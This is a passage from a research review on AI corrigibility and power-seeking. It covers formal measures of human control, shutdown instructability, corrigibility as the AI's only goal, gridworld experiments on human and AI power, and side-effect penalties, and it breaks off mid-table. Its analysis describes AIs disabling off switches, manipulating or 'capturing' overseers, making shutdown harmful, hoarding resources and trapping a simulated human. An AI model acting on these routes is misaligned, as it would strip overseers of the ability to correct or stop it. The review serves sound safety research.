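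An AI that always forces a colour, or that disables the terminal on its first move, gets the lowest possible score. Manipulation lowers the score, but persuasion doesn't, because the human has plans that resist it. Suppose her only plans are to enter one of four policies, all different from the AI's present one. Without manipulation, her influence over the next turn is 2 bits. If manipulation has a 25% chance of cancelling her entry, her influence falls to 1.5 bits, and if the chance is 100%, it falls to zero. Turner notes that for almost every reward function that depends only on the state of the room, the optimal policy is to force a colour.

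C does not depend on what the human wants. Turner imagines an AI that does the opposite of whatever the human asks. If told to go left, it adopts a policy of going right. Each instruction still produces a different policy, so she has as many bits of influence as she would have over an obedient AI. If she knows about the reversal, she can ask for the opposite of what she wants and lose nothing, but if she doesn't, her AU may be terrible. AU differs between these two cases because it depends on pol, the plan she would actually follow for each goal, while C is the same in both.

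In another of Turner's cases, the AI kills the human just before changing its policy as she asked. She did correct it, so C is high. C leaves out what the human loses by making a correction. It also counts trivial changes. A choice among 1,024 ringtones is worth 10 bits, while a choice between running the AI and stopping it is worth only 1. Turner concluded that C captures part of the idea of corrigibility but would be unsafe as a target for a capable AI.

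### Why rewarding outcomes rarely favours correction

Turner also asked how often an agent would do best by accepting a correction. Suppose an agent can move among three rooms, A, B and C, for ten steps, and its reward depends on which room it ends in. Its designers plan to give it a new policy that takes it to A. If it disables correction on its first step, it can end in any of the three rooms.

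If B or C has the highest reward, the agent disables correction. If A has the highest reward, the agent may accept the correction, but it would have gone to A anyway, so the correction achieves nothing. A has the highest reward in a third of the ways to assign three different rewards to the rooms. With n rooms and n different rewards, that share is 1/n.

The designers want to decide later which room is best. The agent will accept correction to any of the three only if they all have the same reward. A constant reward meets this condition, but it makes every policy optimal, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful. A bonus for being corrected gives the agent a reason to get the designers to step in, as a high value on shutdown does in Soares and colleagues' model.

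Giving the designers a greater variety of possible corrections doesn't remove the problem. At least one correction is then more likely to suit the agent's original goal, but if one does, the agent has a reason to steer the designers towards it.

This is another argument from shuffled rewards, so it is weak evidence about how often training would produce an agent that resists. It is stronger as an argument about design, because it shows what a fixed reward for final outcomes can't do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a related result about environments that contain a shutdown action, a way for the agent to tamper with its rewards, and catastrophes that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive. No single reward function can satisfy all five of the paper's corrigibility criteria, adapted from Soares and colleagues, in every such environment.

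Nayebi and Hudson get around the obstacle by changing what the AI optimises. Nayebi gives it five scores, weighted so that the more important ones dominate. In order of priority, they cover: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Hudson has the AI predict how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates to its goal without losing any reward. The AI then picks the action with the highest predicted reward, without looking further ahead. Actually preventing an update gains the AI nothing, because it already predicts rewards as if it could.

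### When an off switch protects its owner

Carey and Everitt study human influence through a single request to shut down. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. Some people enjoy this, but others would be better off without it. The chatbot can influence whether a person asks it to stop, and if the person does ask, it can open a new window and continue.

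In their model, the AI acts first. The human then requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and the AI acts again. Finally it is either shut down, together with any other AIs it has created (S = 0), or still running. U is the human's payoff, measured so that 0 is neutral. They define three conditions:

- The AI is *obedient* if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. It would certainly shut down on request, even in situations where the human wouldn't actually make one.
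- The human is *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever E[U | her information] < E[U if shut down | her information]. She may also request it when she doesn't need to.
- The AI is *cautious* if E[U if shut down] ≥ 0, so that shutting it down does no harm on average.

An AI is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Without the caution requirement, an AI could avoid shutdown by making it harmful. For example, it could take over a hospital's life support so that turning the AI off would kill patients. It wouldn't need to resist shutdown, because a vigilant human wouldn't ask for it.

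The proof that such an AI does no harm on average takes three steps:

1. Whenever the human's information implies that continuing is worse than stopping, she asks the AI to stop, because she is vigilant. It stops, because it is obedient.
2. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Her expected payoff is therefore at least what she would get by always shutting the AI down.
3. Because the AI is cautious, always shutting it down gives her at least 0.

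Vigilance has to hold with probability one, because no fixed rate of lapses is safe unless something limits the damage each lapse can do. Suppose that letting the AI continue is worth 3 to the human in 60% of cases and −5 in the other 40%, that shutdown is worth 0, and that she can tell the cases apart. If she stops the AI in every bad case, her expected value is 1.8. If she misses one bad case in ten, it is still 1.6. But if a bad case is worth −50 instead of −5, the same lapse rate lowers it to −0.2.

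### Non-obstruction under changes of goal

The proof so far concerns the goal the human actually has. Carey and Everitt cover other goals by letting her values and behaviour change. They call an AI non-obstructive for a given set of such changes if she does at least as well after each one as she would with the AI shut down.

Turner uses a different baseline, a world where nobody switches the AI on. Suppose the human's payoff in that world is 0, but once activated, the AI does so much damage that she gets −10 if she shuts it down and −8 if she lets it continue. The AI is non-obstructive by Carey and Everitt's definition, because −8 is better than −10, but obstructive by Turner's, because −8 is worse than 0. This AI fails the caution condition. An AI that meets all three conditions for every goal in a set is also non-obstructive in Turner's sense, provided the neutral payoff for each goal is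 what the human would get if the AI were never switched on.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all *vigilance-preserving* changes, meaning changes in the human's values and behaviour that leave her vigilant wherever she was before. One direction follows from the first two steps of the earlier proof. For the other, they construct a goal for each way the AI could fail. If the human sometimes fails to request shutdown when she should, they give her a goal for which continuing in those cases is extremely bad. If the AI would ever disobey, they give her a goal for which disobedience is extremely bad, and have her make the request it would refuse.

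An AI that only knows what people want doesn't offer this protection. In the chatbot example, one policy manipulates the person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite of what she says. Because the chatbot knows her values, it stops exactly when it should. But if she comes to care only about having her instructions obeyed, this policy gives her −1, while shutting the chatbot down would give her 0.

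The theorem is the best formal support for link 4, but its assumptions are demanding:

- The human has a payoff function, and the only correction she can make is a single request to shut down.
- Her expected payoffs depend on what the AI's policy really is. If the AI has tricked her into thinking a harmful plan is safe, she is not vigilant. Ensuring vigilance therefore includes preventing her from being fooled.
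- The theorem leaves out goals that would make her less attentive. Someone who watches an AI carefully while it handles her money might hardly watch it if she cared only about her garden. Turner's pol includes such lapses, so the theorem covers fewer counterfactual people than "whatever their goals" suggests.

Vigilance and caution are also hard to check in practice, because checking requires the human's payoff function, and designers who had that function could simply build an AI to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human. They also examine three earlier designs and find that none guarantees shutdown instructability without strong assumptions. For example, an AI that receives compensation for being shut down has no reason to avoid the request, but it may still build other AIs that won't obey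 shutdown requests.

Shutdown instructability also permits some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure helps them more than the manipulation harms them, a vigilant human has no reason to request shutdown. The AI's power grows without contradicting the proof, which guarantees only that the human is no worse off overall.

This guarantee depends on the human. Turner's examples had suggested that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, and Nayebi proves that they are. Nayebi recovers the guarantee for the five-score design by assuming that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless.

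### Making human control the AI's only goal

If an AI is corrigible but also has other goals, those goals may give it reasons to resist correction. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose giving the AI only one goal: to empower its *principal*, the person or group in charge, to understand, guide and correct it. The AI would preserve itself only as the principal's tool, and would acquire resources only on the principal's instructions and for the principal's use.

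Such an AI draws cats when told to, although the pictures don't help anyone correct it. Spoken orders are part of how the principal corrects the AI, so ignoring even one would weaken that control. For the same reason, Potham and Harms count it as a failure if the AI is told to throw out the food in a pantry and gives the edible part to a food bank, or if it refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The goal protects the principal's control but doesn't protect other people from the principal, so Potham and Harms also call for legal liability, audits and technical limits on what a principal can order.

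The proposal went largely untested for some time. Harms said in an interview with Wilbin, recorded in October 2025, that essentially no empirical work had followed it.

Harms had also tried to express the goal as a formula. The idea is that a person has power if the world responds to what she does. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, at random from a fixed distribution. Then

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

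Here d is the outcome if the person acts on v while everything else about her, such as her facial expression, fits v′. d′ is the outcome if her actions fit v′ too. Both outcomes are scored by v, so the difference between their scores is what she gains by acting on v instead of v′.

In Harms's example, a queen named Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring the right dish 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If she ordered according to random values, her meals would be worth 13.3 on average, so her power is the difference, about 31. With servants who never make a mistake, it rises to about 57. If the servants read her face and bring her favourite regardless of what she orders, she eats pizza every day, but her power is zero because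 her orders make no difference.

The measure of corrigibility multiplies two quantities. The first is how much the AI's policy raises the principal's power, compared with the AI doing nothing. The second is how similar the principal's values are, on a scale from 0 to 1, to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Without the second, the AI would have no reason to avoid brainwashing the principal.

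Harms warned from the start that the formula was wrong in places. The second factor discourages the AI from teaching philosophy, because that might change someone's values, and it can stop the AI from protecting the principal against manipulation by others. If the AI's score is an average over many days, the AI may also refuse to shut down today because it could still be useful to tomorrow's principal.

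Harms later found a much worse flaw, caused by the formula's minus sign. In a constructed example, Alice is equally likely to prefer pizza or cake, and values her favourite at 1, the other at 0 and gruel at −1. Servants who always bring what she orders give her a power of 0.5. If they instead bring what she orders only when her face shows that she wants something else, and bring gruel when her face and her order agree, her power rises to 1, because the gruel makes the subtracted term as low as possible. In real life her face and her order nearly always agree, so she would nearly always get gruel. By the same reasoning, an AI that maximised the formula would have an incentive to ruin the world by the standards of as many different values as it could.

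Without the subtracted term, the obedient servants score 1 and the gruel servants score 0. But when orders are ambiguous, an AI that maximises the remaining term may gather power until it knows what the principal wants, because power helps fulfil most possible wishes. Harms kept the formula only as a warning.

Harms still favours the goal itself, on the grounds that people might be able to repair a nearly corrigible AI. But this hope has weakened too, because a small improvement in corrigibility may require a very different kind of mind, and tests may stop revealing flaws long before they are gone.

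### Human welfare without human control

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats people's effective power to override an AI as the product of their capacity to intervene and their propensity to do so. An AI can therefore remove this power by making sure that nobody uses the off switch, even if the switch still works. An AI whose goal is human welfare has good reason not to kill people, since that would destroy what it values, but it can lower their propensity to intervene without making them less happy.

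Propensity can fall for good reasons. Clark calls the fall trust when overseers see clearly what the AI does and decide to leave it alone. The fall is capture if the AI has degraded their information, their options or their ability to act together. A goal that counts only welfare may hardly penalise capture, because the overseers are so few. If a thousand people oversee an AI that serves eight billion, their welfare makes up one eight-millionth of a goal that counts everyone equally, so the AI could ruin all thousand lives with almost no loss on that goal.

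Clark limits the argument to an AI that is settled on its goal and sees no value in being corrected. An AI that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them well informed. The incentive for capture may also be absent if capture would do the AI's goal more harm than good, or if that goal includes people's control over their own lives as part of their welfare. The argument establishes an incentive where these exceptions don't apply, but how many real systems that covers is an open question.

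Neither Turner's C nor Carey and Everitt's theorem reliably detects capture. C can stay high because it depends on the plans people could follow, even those they are very unlikely to follow. If the AI really does serve the captured overseers' welfare, they are vigilant even if they never press the switch, because they never need to. If they had valued being in charge, they would have needed to press it but wouldn't have. The theorem doesn't cover that change of values because it doesn't preserve vigilance.

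### Four cases

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to particular AIs. In the table, non-obstruction uses Turner's baseline, and "Harms's formula" means the measure of the principal's power.

| The AI | Non-obstruction | Policy modification (C) | Shutdown instructability | Harms's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables its off switch and pursues its own goal | Fails for most goals if the AI is powerful | Zero if people can't change it in any other way | Fails, because it is disobedient | Low if it also ignores what people do |
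| Hoards resources but obeys | Fails for goals that need the hoard, unless people reclaim it in time | High | Passes only if people stop it when they should and stopping it does no harm | High while the principal can still direct the hoard |
| Empowers people but can't be corrected | Passes | Zero | Fails, because it is disobedient | Can be high |
| Manipulates everyone into the same choices | Fails for goals that those choices serve badly | Zero if no human plan can resist | Can pass if the benefits outweigh the harm | Zero |

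Turner had already used the AI that empowers people but can't be corrected to argue that influence over an AI isn't necessary for keeping one's AU. The obedient hoarder shows why it isn't sufficient either. Suppose again that there are 100 units of some resource, of which humans could use 90, and that the AI takes 80. It changes its policy whenever the human asks. If she tells it to return the hoard after it has used up a fraction k, she ends up short by

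max(0, 80k − 10)

units. She loses nothing if she acts before the AI has used an eighth of the hoard. If she waits until half is gone she loses 30 units, and if she waits until it is all gone she loses 70. Throughout this time she can install exactly as many policies as on the first day, so C stays the same while the value of her influence drains away.

Vigilance and caution add requirements that C omits. A vigilant human stops the AI as soon as continuing becomes worse than stopping. Caution requires that stopping the AI at that point leaves her no worse off than the neutral level.

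Who can use the resources also depends on whom the hoarding AI obeys. If it answers to one principal, she can order it to hand them over, but her neighbours can't. If she is happy for it to keep hoarding, its obedience to her helps keep the resources from them. Yang and colleagues' theorem about assistants and bystanders describes a similar loss. Potham and Harms leave AIs that answer to a team or a democratic public to later research.

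## Gridworld measurements of human and AI power

Harris and simonsdsuo (the username of Simon Suo), in *Instrumental convergence* (2022), computed the POWER of a simulated human and a simulated AI in every possible situation on small grids, the largest with 31 cells. Their series of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, is about whether AIs that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. In the worlds they report, situations that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less, even when the two agents' goals were unrelated. This is the most direct experimental evidence on link 2, the claim that an AI's gain in power is a human loss, but the result depends heavily on what the simulated goals are about.

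### How the experiment works

Each agent occupies one cell of the grid. At every step, both agents move at once, either to a neighbouring cell or not at all. A joint state is a pair of positions, so a 3×3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 of them. A goal is a reward function that gives every joint state its own random number between 0 and 1. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H for the human and R_A for the AI.
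2. Work out the human's best policy for R_H while the AI moves at random. This represents people who learned to live in the world before anyone built a capable AI.
3. Freeze the human's policy.
4. Work out the AI's best policy for R_A against that frozen policy.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average the results to get both agents' POWER at every joint state.

Freezing the human represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still. The two measures are

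POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)].

V_H is the total discounted reward that the human collects from s when she follows her frozen policy and the AI follows its trained one. V_A is what the AI collects in the same game, and E is the average over pairs of reward functions. (The main text of the posts subtracts R_A in the human's formula, which is a misprint. It wouldn't change the numbers, because both rewards average 1/2.)

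The formulas look alike, but only the AI makes the best possible reply to the other agent. The human follows a frozen policy that was best when the AI moved at random and may no longer be. Human POWER here is therefore an average of attainable utility (AU), with the frozen policies serving as pol, the plans she would really follow. In the multi-agent definition behind the constant-sum theorem, each player's POWER is instead calculated from the best reply available to that player.

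### Identical goals and unrelated goals

If the two agents always have the same reward function, they receive the same reward at the same moment. Their POWER is therefore equal at all 81 joint states of the 3×3 grid, and the correlation between their POWER values is 1.

A central cell offers more moves than a corner, but when the human and the AI have identical goals, human POWER is slightly higher if the AI has the central cell. It is 0.9206 with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner, and 0.9139 with the positions reversed. This is because the AI pursues their common goal more capably than the human does.

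When the researchers then drew the two reward functions independently, the correlation between the agents' POWER fell to about −0.5. Human POWER was highest with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and it fell as the AI's position gave the AI more options. AI POWER hardly depended on where the human was, apparently because the AI could exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. Harris and Suo call this pattern, in which unrelated goals are enough to make the correlation negative, *instrumental misalignment by default*.

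### Why unrelated goals led to opposed POWER

The result is surprising because the agents could share a cell and pass through each other, so neither could block the other's movement. They affected each other only through their goals. Because every joint state has its own reward, the human's reward for standing in a given cell changes completely whenever the AI moves, and the AI's reward changes in the same way whenever the human moves.

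A simplified calculation shows how this produces a negative correlation. Suppose both agents care only about the next step, and the human is at a junction with four options (three directions, or staying put). If the AI has n options, it picks the one with the highest of n random rewards, which averages n/(n + 1). The human chooses a cell without knowing where the AI will go, so each of her options is worth the average of n random rewards. As n grows, each of these averages tends to be closer to 1/2, so she gains less by choosing the best of her four options.

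| AI's position | AI's options | AI's POWER | Human's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Junction | 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Harris and Suo report two figures close to these for short-sighted agents in a maze. The human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when it was at a junction, with the human in the same cell both times.

In the simplified case, training the AI does not harm the human. The AI's goal is unrelated to hers, so from her point of view it is equally likely to take any of its options. It therefore affects her exactly as the randomly moving AI she prepared for would. Her POWER is lower when the AI is at a junction because the AI is harder to predict there, whether or not it has been trained. She would do better only if the AI stood still, which would raise her POWER to 0.80.

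With a longer horizon, training could matter more, because an AI that heads for a preferred joint state and stays there behaves very differently from one that wanders. The human's frozen policy might then work poorly. But the correlations can't separate this effect from the unpredictability that was already there.

In the experiments without collisions, the misalignment comes entirely from goals that depend on where the other agent is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could still pass through each other, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. The correlation between human and AI POWER over all 81 joint states would then be exactly zero.

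The simulated humans have strong preferences about every cell the AI might occupy. This assumption is somewhat plausible, because the AI's position could represent the things an AI controls, such as a dam or a bank's computers, and people care about the state of those. But people are indifferent to most of what goes on around them, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much two agents with unrelated goals affect each other.

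### How similar the goals have to be

The researchers also looked for the point between unrelated and identical goals at which the correlation in POWER reaches zero. They gave the AI exactly the human's reward function with probability β and an unrelated one otherwise, so β is the correlation between the two agents' rewards. The correlation in POWER was negative for β below about 0.2 and positive above that.

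This threshold is easy to misread. It doesn't describe an AI whose goal slightly resembles the human's. At β = 0.2, the AI shares her goal completely in one draw out of five and ignores it in the other four. Each agent's POWER at a state is then simply a weighted average,

POWER_β = β × POWER_1 + (1 − β) × POWER_0,

where POWER_1 is its value with identical goals and POWER_0 its value with unrelated ones. Where the correlation crosses zero depends on how much POWER varies from state to state in each of the two cases, which in turn depends on the grid. Mixing the goals differently, for example by giving the AI a blurred copy of the human's goal every time, could move the threshold. Harris and Suo say that the shape of the curve depends strongly on the method of mixing. They also suggest that the similarity needed to avoid conflict could be evidence of how hard alignment is. The 0.2 can't serve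 that purpose, since it belongs to one way of mixing goals on one nine-cell grid.

### The maze and the blocked corridor

The larger experiments use a maze of 31 cells on a 7×7 grid, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. In all of them, the human and the AI have unrelated goals. The researchers compared short-sighted agents, with a discount rate γ of 0.1, and far-sighted agents, with a γ of 0.99. A reward 50 steps away is worth practically nothing to the short-sighted agents and about 60% of its full value to the far-sighted ones.

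They then added a rule that the agents may not occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states. An agent standing in a corridor now blocks it. The table gives the correlation between human and AI POWER in each case.

| Agents | May share a cell | May not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When agents can share a cell, the far-sighted ones are *less* opposed than the short-sighted ones. In earlier experiments in the series, with a single agent, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at whichever junction was nearby, while a far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris and Suo had thought that far-sighted agents might therefore compete for those cells, but without collisions both can be there at once.

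Under the no-sharing rule, when the short-sighted agents are next to each other, each blocks one of the other's moves, so both lose POWER. In one joint state, where the AI is in the cell beside the human, the rule lowers her POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. In another, where the AI is at a junction further away, her POWER only falls from 0.653 to 0.651, so she now has more POWER there than in the first state. This shared loss when the agents are adjacent makes the correlation between their POWER less negative.

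For far-sighted agents, the rule makes matters worse because it lets the AI trap the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. If the human is in one of two cells there and the AI reaches the entrance before she does, she can't get out. Her POWER is much lower in those two cells when the AI is close enough to trap her. The AI's POWER is highest in these same joint states, where it is two steps from being able to shut her in.

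The AI gains even though it has no interest in harming her. Its rewards depend on both their positions, so holding her in place gives it more control over which rewards it receives. But blocking also restricts the AI, because it has to stay at the entrance to keep her in. Harris noted in a discussion of the results that the AI's POWER is higher when it can still choose whether to block than when it is already blocking. Across many goals, then, having the option to trap her is more valuable than trapping her. The published figures don't show how often an AI would use that option, which depends on its particular goal.

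As γ varied, signs of corridor blocking appeared rather abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised the researchers. Below that level, the AI gained no visible benefit from being near the entrance. Blocking reduces the AI's freedom immediately and benefits it over many later steps, so it makes sense that only a patient agent would gain from it. The evidence so far comes from one corridor in one maze, but if the same thing happens in larger worlds, tests of short-sighted agents could miss a conflict that appears once agents plan further ahead.

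Corridor blocking supports link 2 better than the correlations without collisions do, because one agent physically removes the other's options and benefits from being able to do so. This resembles the example of the settlement whose new owner keeps the old one out. But the benefit still depends partly on goals that refer to the human's position. An AI that cared only about its own cell would benefit from shutting the human in only if she might otherwise get in its way.

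### What the figures leave out

The correlations compare joint states within a world that always contains the trained AI. They don't compare that world with a baseline, such as the world without the AI. An AI could leave the human better off than before in all 961 states and still produce a correlation of −0.54, provided she gained least where the AI had the most POWER. It could also leave her worse off in every state and produce a positive correlation. The same software could in principle provide part of the baseline comparison by computing human POWER at each state, first with the AI moving at random and then after training. The difference would be the effect of the AI's training on human POWER, which would be zero in the simplified one-step case above.

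A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. Moving the AI from the corridor to the junction lowered the human's POWER by 0.027, or about 4%. If every such difference were a hundred times smaller, the correlation would be the same. Because POWER is an average over goals, the figures offer little evidence about link 3, that the loss is spread across human goals.

Harris and Suo also acknowledge a weakness in β, the correlation between the agents' rewards. Two agents can agree about almost everything and disagree about the outcome that matters most. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, and the human and the AI rank 99 of them in the same order. The human puts the remaining outcome last, and the AI puts it first. The correlation between their rankings is about 0.94, yet an AI that can bring about any outcome will choose the one the human likes least. Harris and Suo therefore say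 that a correlation coefficient isn't a useful measure of alignment for any real application.

A positive correlation in POWER doesn't rule out conflict either. Their example is two friends playing Minecraft, a video game in which players mine materials and build with them. They may help each other for most of the game, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't mine that block.

The human in these experiments follows a fixed policy, which the AI knows completely. A person trapped once in the corridor would probably avoid it afterwards, but the simulated human walks in again. Harris said in the discussion that the model is useful for the extreme case of an AI that learns vastly faster than people, but much less useful for the period before that. It is of little use for studying two roughly equal opponents, such as chess players.

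A reader raised another case that the model can't represent. Two agents want to build the same house, but neither can tell what the other is thinking. Each might conclude that it must survive to make sure the house is built properly, and the two could end up fighting over resources despite having identical goals. Harris agreed that the model doesn't cover agents with imperfect information. The perfect correlation for identical goals therefore may not hold for all agents that want the same thing.

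The results also depend on how the human is trained. In all the published multi-agent experiments, she learned alongside an AI that moved at random. This choice made a fairly large difference in early tests. When the untrained AI followed a fixed routine instead, the human tended to learn a policy that the trained AI could exploit more easily. People who have adapted to one predictable machine might be similarly vulnerable when a different one replaces it, though the researchers published no figures on this.

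The researchers are cautious about generalising from their findings. They ran hundreds of experiments and reported a handful, which they describe as existence proofs and anecdotal examples. They believe instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, and say it would be good news if they were wrong. They would like to see tests with other kinds of goals, since real-world rewards are sparser than random numbers spread evenly over every state, and a few outcomes matter far more than the rest.

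### POWERplay and later gridworld work

Gladstone AI released the software behind the experiments as POWERplay, a free Python toolkit, to make such tests easier. It estimates POWER for one or two agents in any small world the user defines, and it includes commands to reproduce every figure in the series. Its developers hoped a graduate student with some Python experience could reproduce their results within an hour and produce new ones within a week.

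No replication or extension of the two-agent experiments appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Clark cites POWERplay as evidence that researchers can now measure power-seeking in gridworlds, but reports no new runs. The numbers therefore still rest on the original team's work from four years earlier.

The closest recent experiment is by Yang and colleagues, whose theorem about users and bystanders comes with a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid. On a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes, an AI assistant learns to help a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursues her own goals. The researchers compare the bystander's empowerment, her influence over the situation three steps later, with her empowerment when the assistant acts at random. The POWER correlations lack such a comparison with a reference AI.

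The researchers trained two kinds of assistant, one that maximises the user's empowerment and one that infers the user's goal and helps with it. For each of four levels of ability, they generated 100 layouts and counted those in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
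|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander often loses influence to an assistant that isn't trying to harm her, but in four of the eight conditions this happens in fewer than half of the layouts. A more capable assistant isn't always worse for her. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment harms her in fewer layouts when it can move any box than when it has to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because it has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. When the assistant can freeze her, the harm depends mainly on its objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats her movements as interference and stops them, while the empowerment-maximising assistant already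 expects her to move at random and has less reason to stop her.

Some of the assistants behave like the AI in the maze. One that can push boxes but not pull them back ends up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant leaves it there because the user never needs that corner. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes free her. She loses nothing compared with having no assistant, since the box would have stayed there anyway.

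These rates count any fall in empowerment, however small, so they don't show how much the bystanders lost. As in the maze, the simulated people never adapt. Because empowerment doesn't depend on goals, the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about POWER.

Two theoretical papers address some of these gaps. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines human power across many possible goals, using a model of people who adjust to what the AI has already done. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) measures a person's loss against what she could have attained with no AI, and rejects POWER because it depends on a chosen distribution of goals. Neither paper reports measurements in a simulated world like Harris and Suo's.

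## Experiments with agents built to protect or increase human power

Most of the simulated AIs described so far had no reason to protect what people could do. If people lose power when an AI gains it, then an AI that limits its own power, or tries to increase a person's, should leave people able to achieve more. Researchers have built both kinds of agent, mostly in small simulated worlds. The agents often did what their designers intended, but few of the experiments measured what a human could achieve.

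### Attainable utility preservation

Turner developed attainable utility preservation (AUP) to prevent side effects, meaning damage that an agent does because its designers didn't think to forbid it. For example, a factory robot that earns reward only for assembling widgets might spill paint or break a conveyor belt. Nobody can list every such accident in advance, but a broken belt makes many goals harder to pursue. Turner therefore had the agent preserve its ability to pursue a set of other, "auxiliary" goals while it did its task.

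For a state s and an action a, the agent pays

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility (AU) for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a, ∅ means doing nothing for a step, and the sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets how much the penalty counts, and scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

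In a made-up example, an agent has two auxiliary goals, for which its AU is 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it, lowers the 10 to 4. The penalty of 6 is divided by the scale of 16 and multiplied by λ. At λ = 0.67, Turner's default, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.25. The agent will walk around the crate if the detour reduces its reward by less than that. An action that raised the 10 to 16 would also reduce the agent's reward by 0.25.

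AUP penalises gains in AU as well as losses because Turner wanted to discourage agents from resisting shutdown. If an agent will be switched off unless it acts, its AU after doing nothing is very low for nearly every goal, and disabling the off-switch raises it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. AUP therefore works partly by penalising gains in power.

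Turner tested it in five gridworlds, each with one kind of harm the agent could do: wedge a crate in a corner, run into a pedestrian, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be destroyed, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. By default, the agent had 30 random auxiliary goals. The table shows which versions achieved the best possible outcome. In the off-switch world, the best outcome was for the agent to be shut down without completing its task.

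| Agent | Crate | Pedestrian | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

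The failures depend heavily on the baseline, which is the state the agent compares the world with. The vase would have been smashed if the agent had never acted, so an agent that uses inaction as its baseline is penalized for saving the vase until it puts the vase back. An agent that compares the world with its starting state treats the pallet's ordinary movement as a change and stops the pallet.

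Looking one step ahead also fails, because it underestimates how much the agent gains by disabling its off-switch. The switch takes two steps to act, and a one-step comparison assumes that an agent that waits now can still disable it on the next move. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch immediately therefore appears to gain only 1. At Turner's discount rate of 0.996, the actual gain over being shut down is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

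Relative reachability, an earlier method from Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. It failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner thinks it would have passed all five tests if it had used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. If so, these two design choices explain AUP's better results, and tracking utilities instead of reachable states made little difference in worlds this small.

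Five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent behave carefully, though none was designed to resemble what the designers wanted. Turner concluded that an agent's AUs for different goals tend to rise and fall together. This gives some support to link 3, the claim that a loss of power spreads across goals. But the goals were random numbers attached to a few dozen states, and the AUs measured what the agent could achieve, not what humans could.

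Too much caution makes the agent useless. Reaching the target ended the episode, so the agent could no longer do anything else. The penalty for losing that ability was λ, which made finishing the task worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

### The Game of Life

Turner and colleagues next tried AUP in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can grow into chaotic ones. A SafeLife agent walks around the grid and earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. It can wreck fragile green patterns just by walking past them, but this doesn't affect its reward. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

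The game has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn its AU for random goals. The researchers instead let the agent explore at random and trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm but with no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's task reward |
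|---|---|---|
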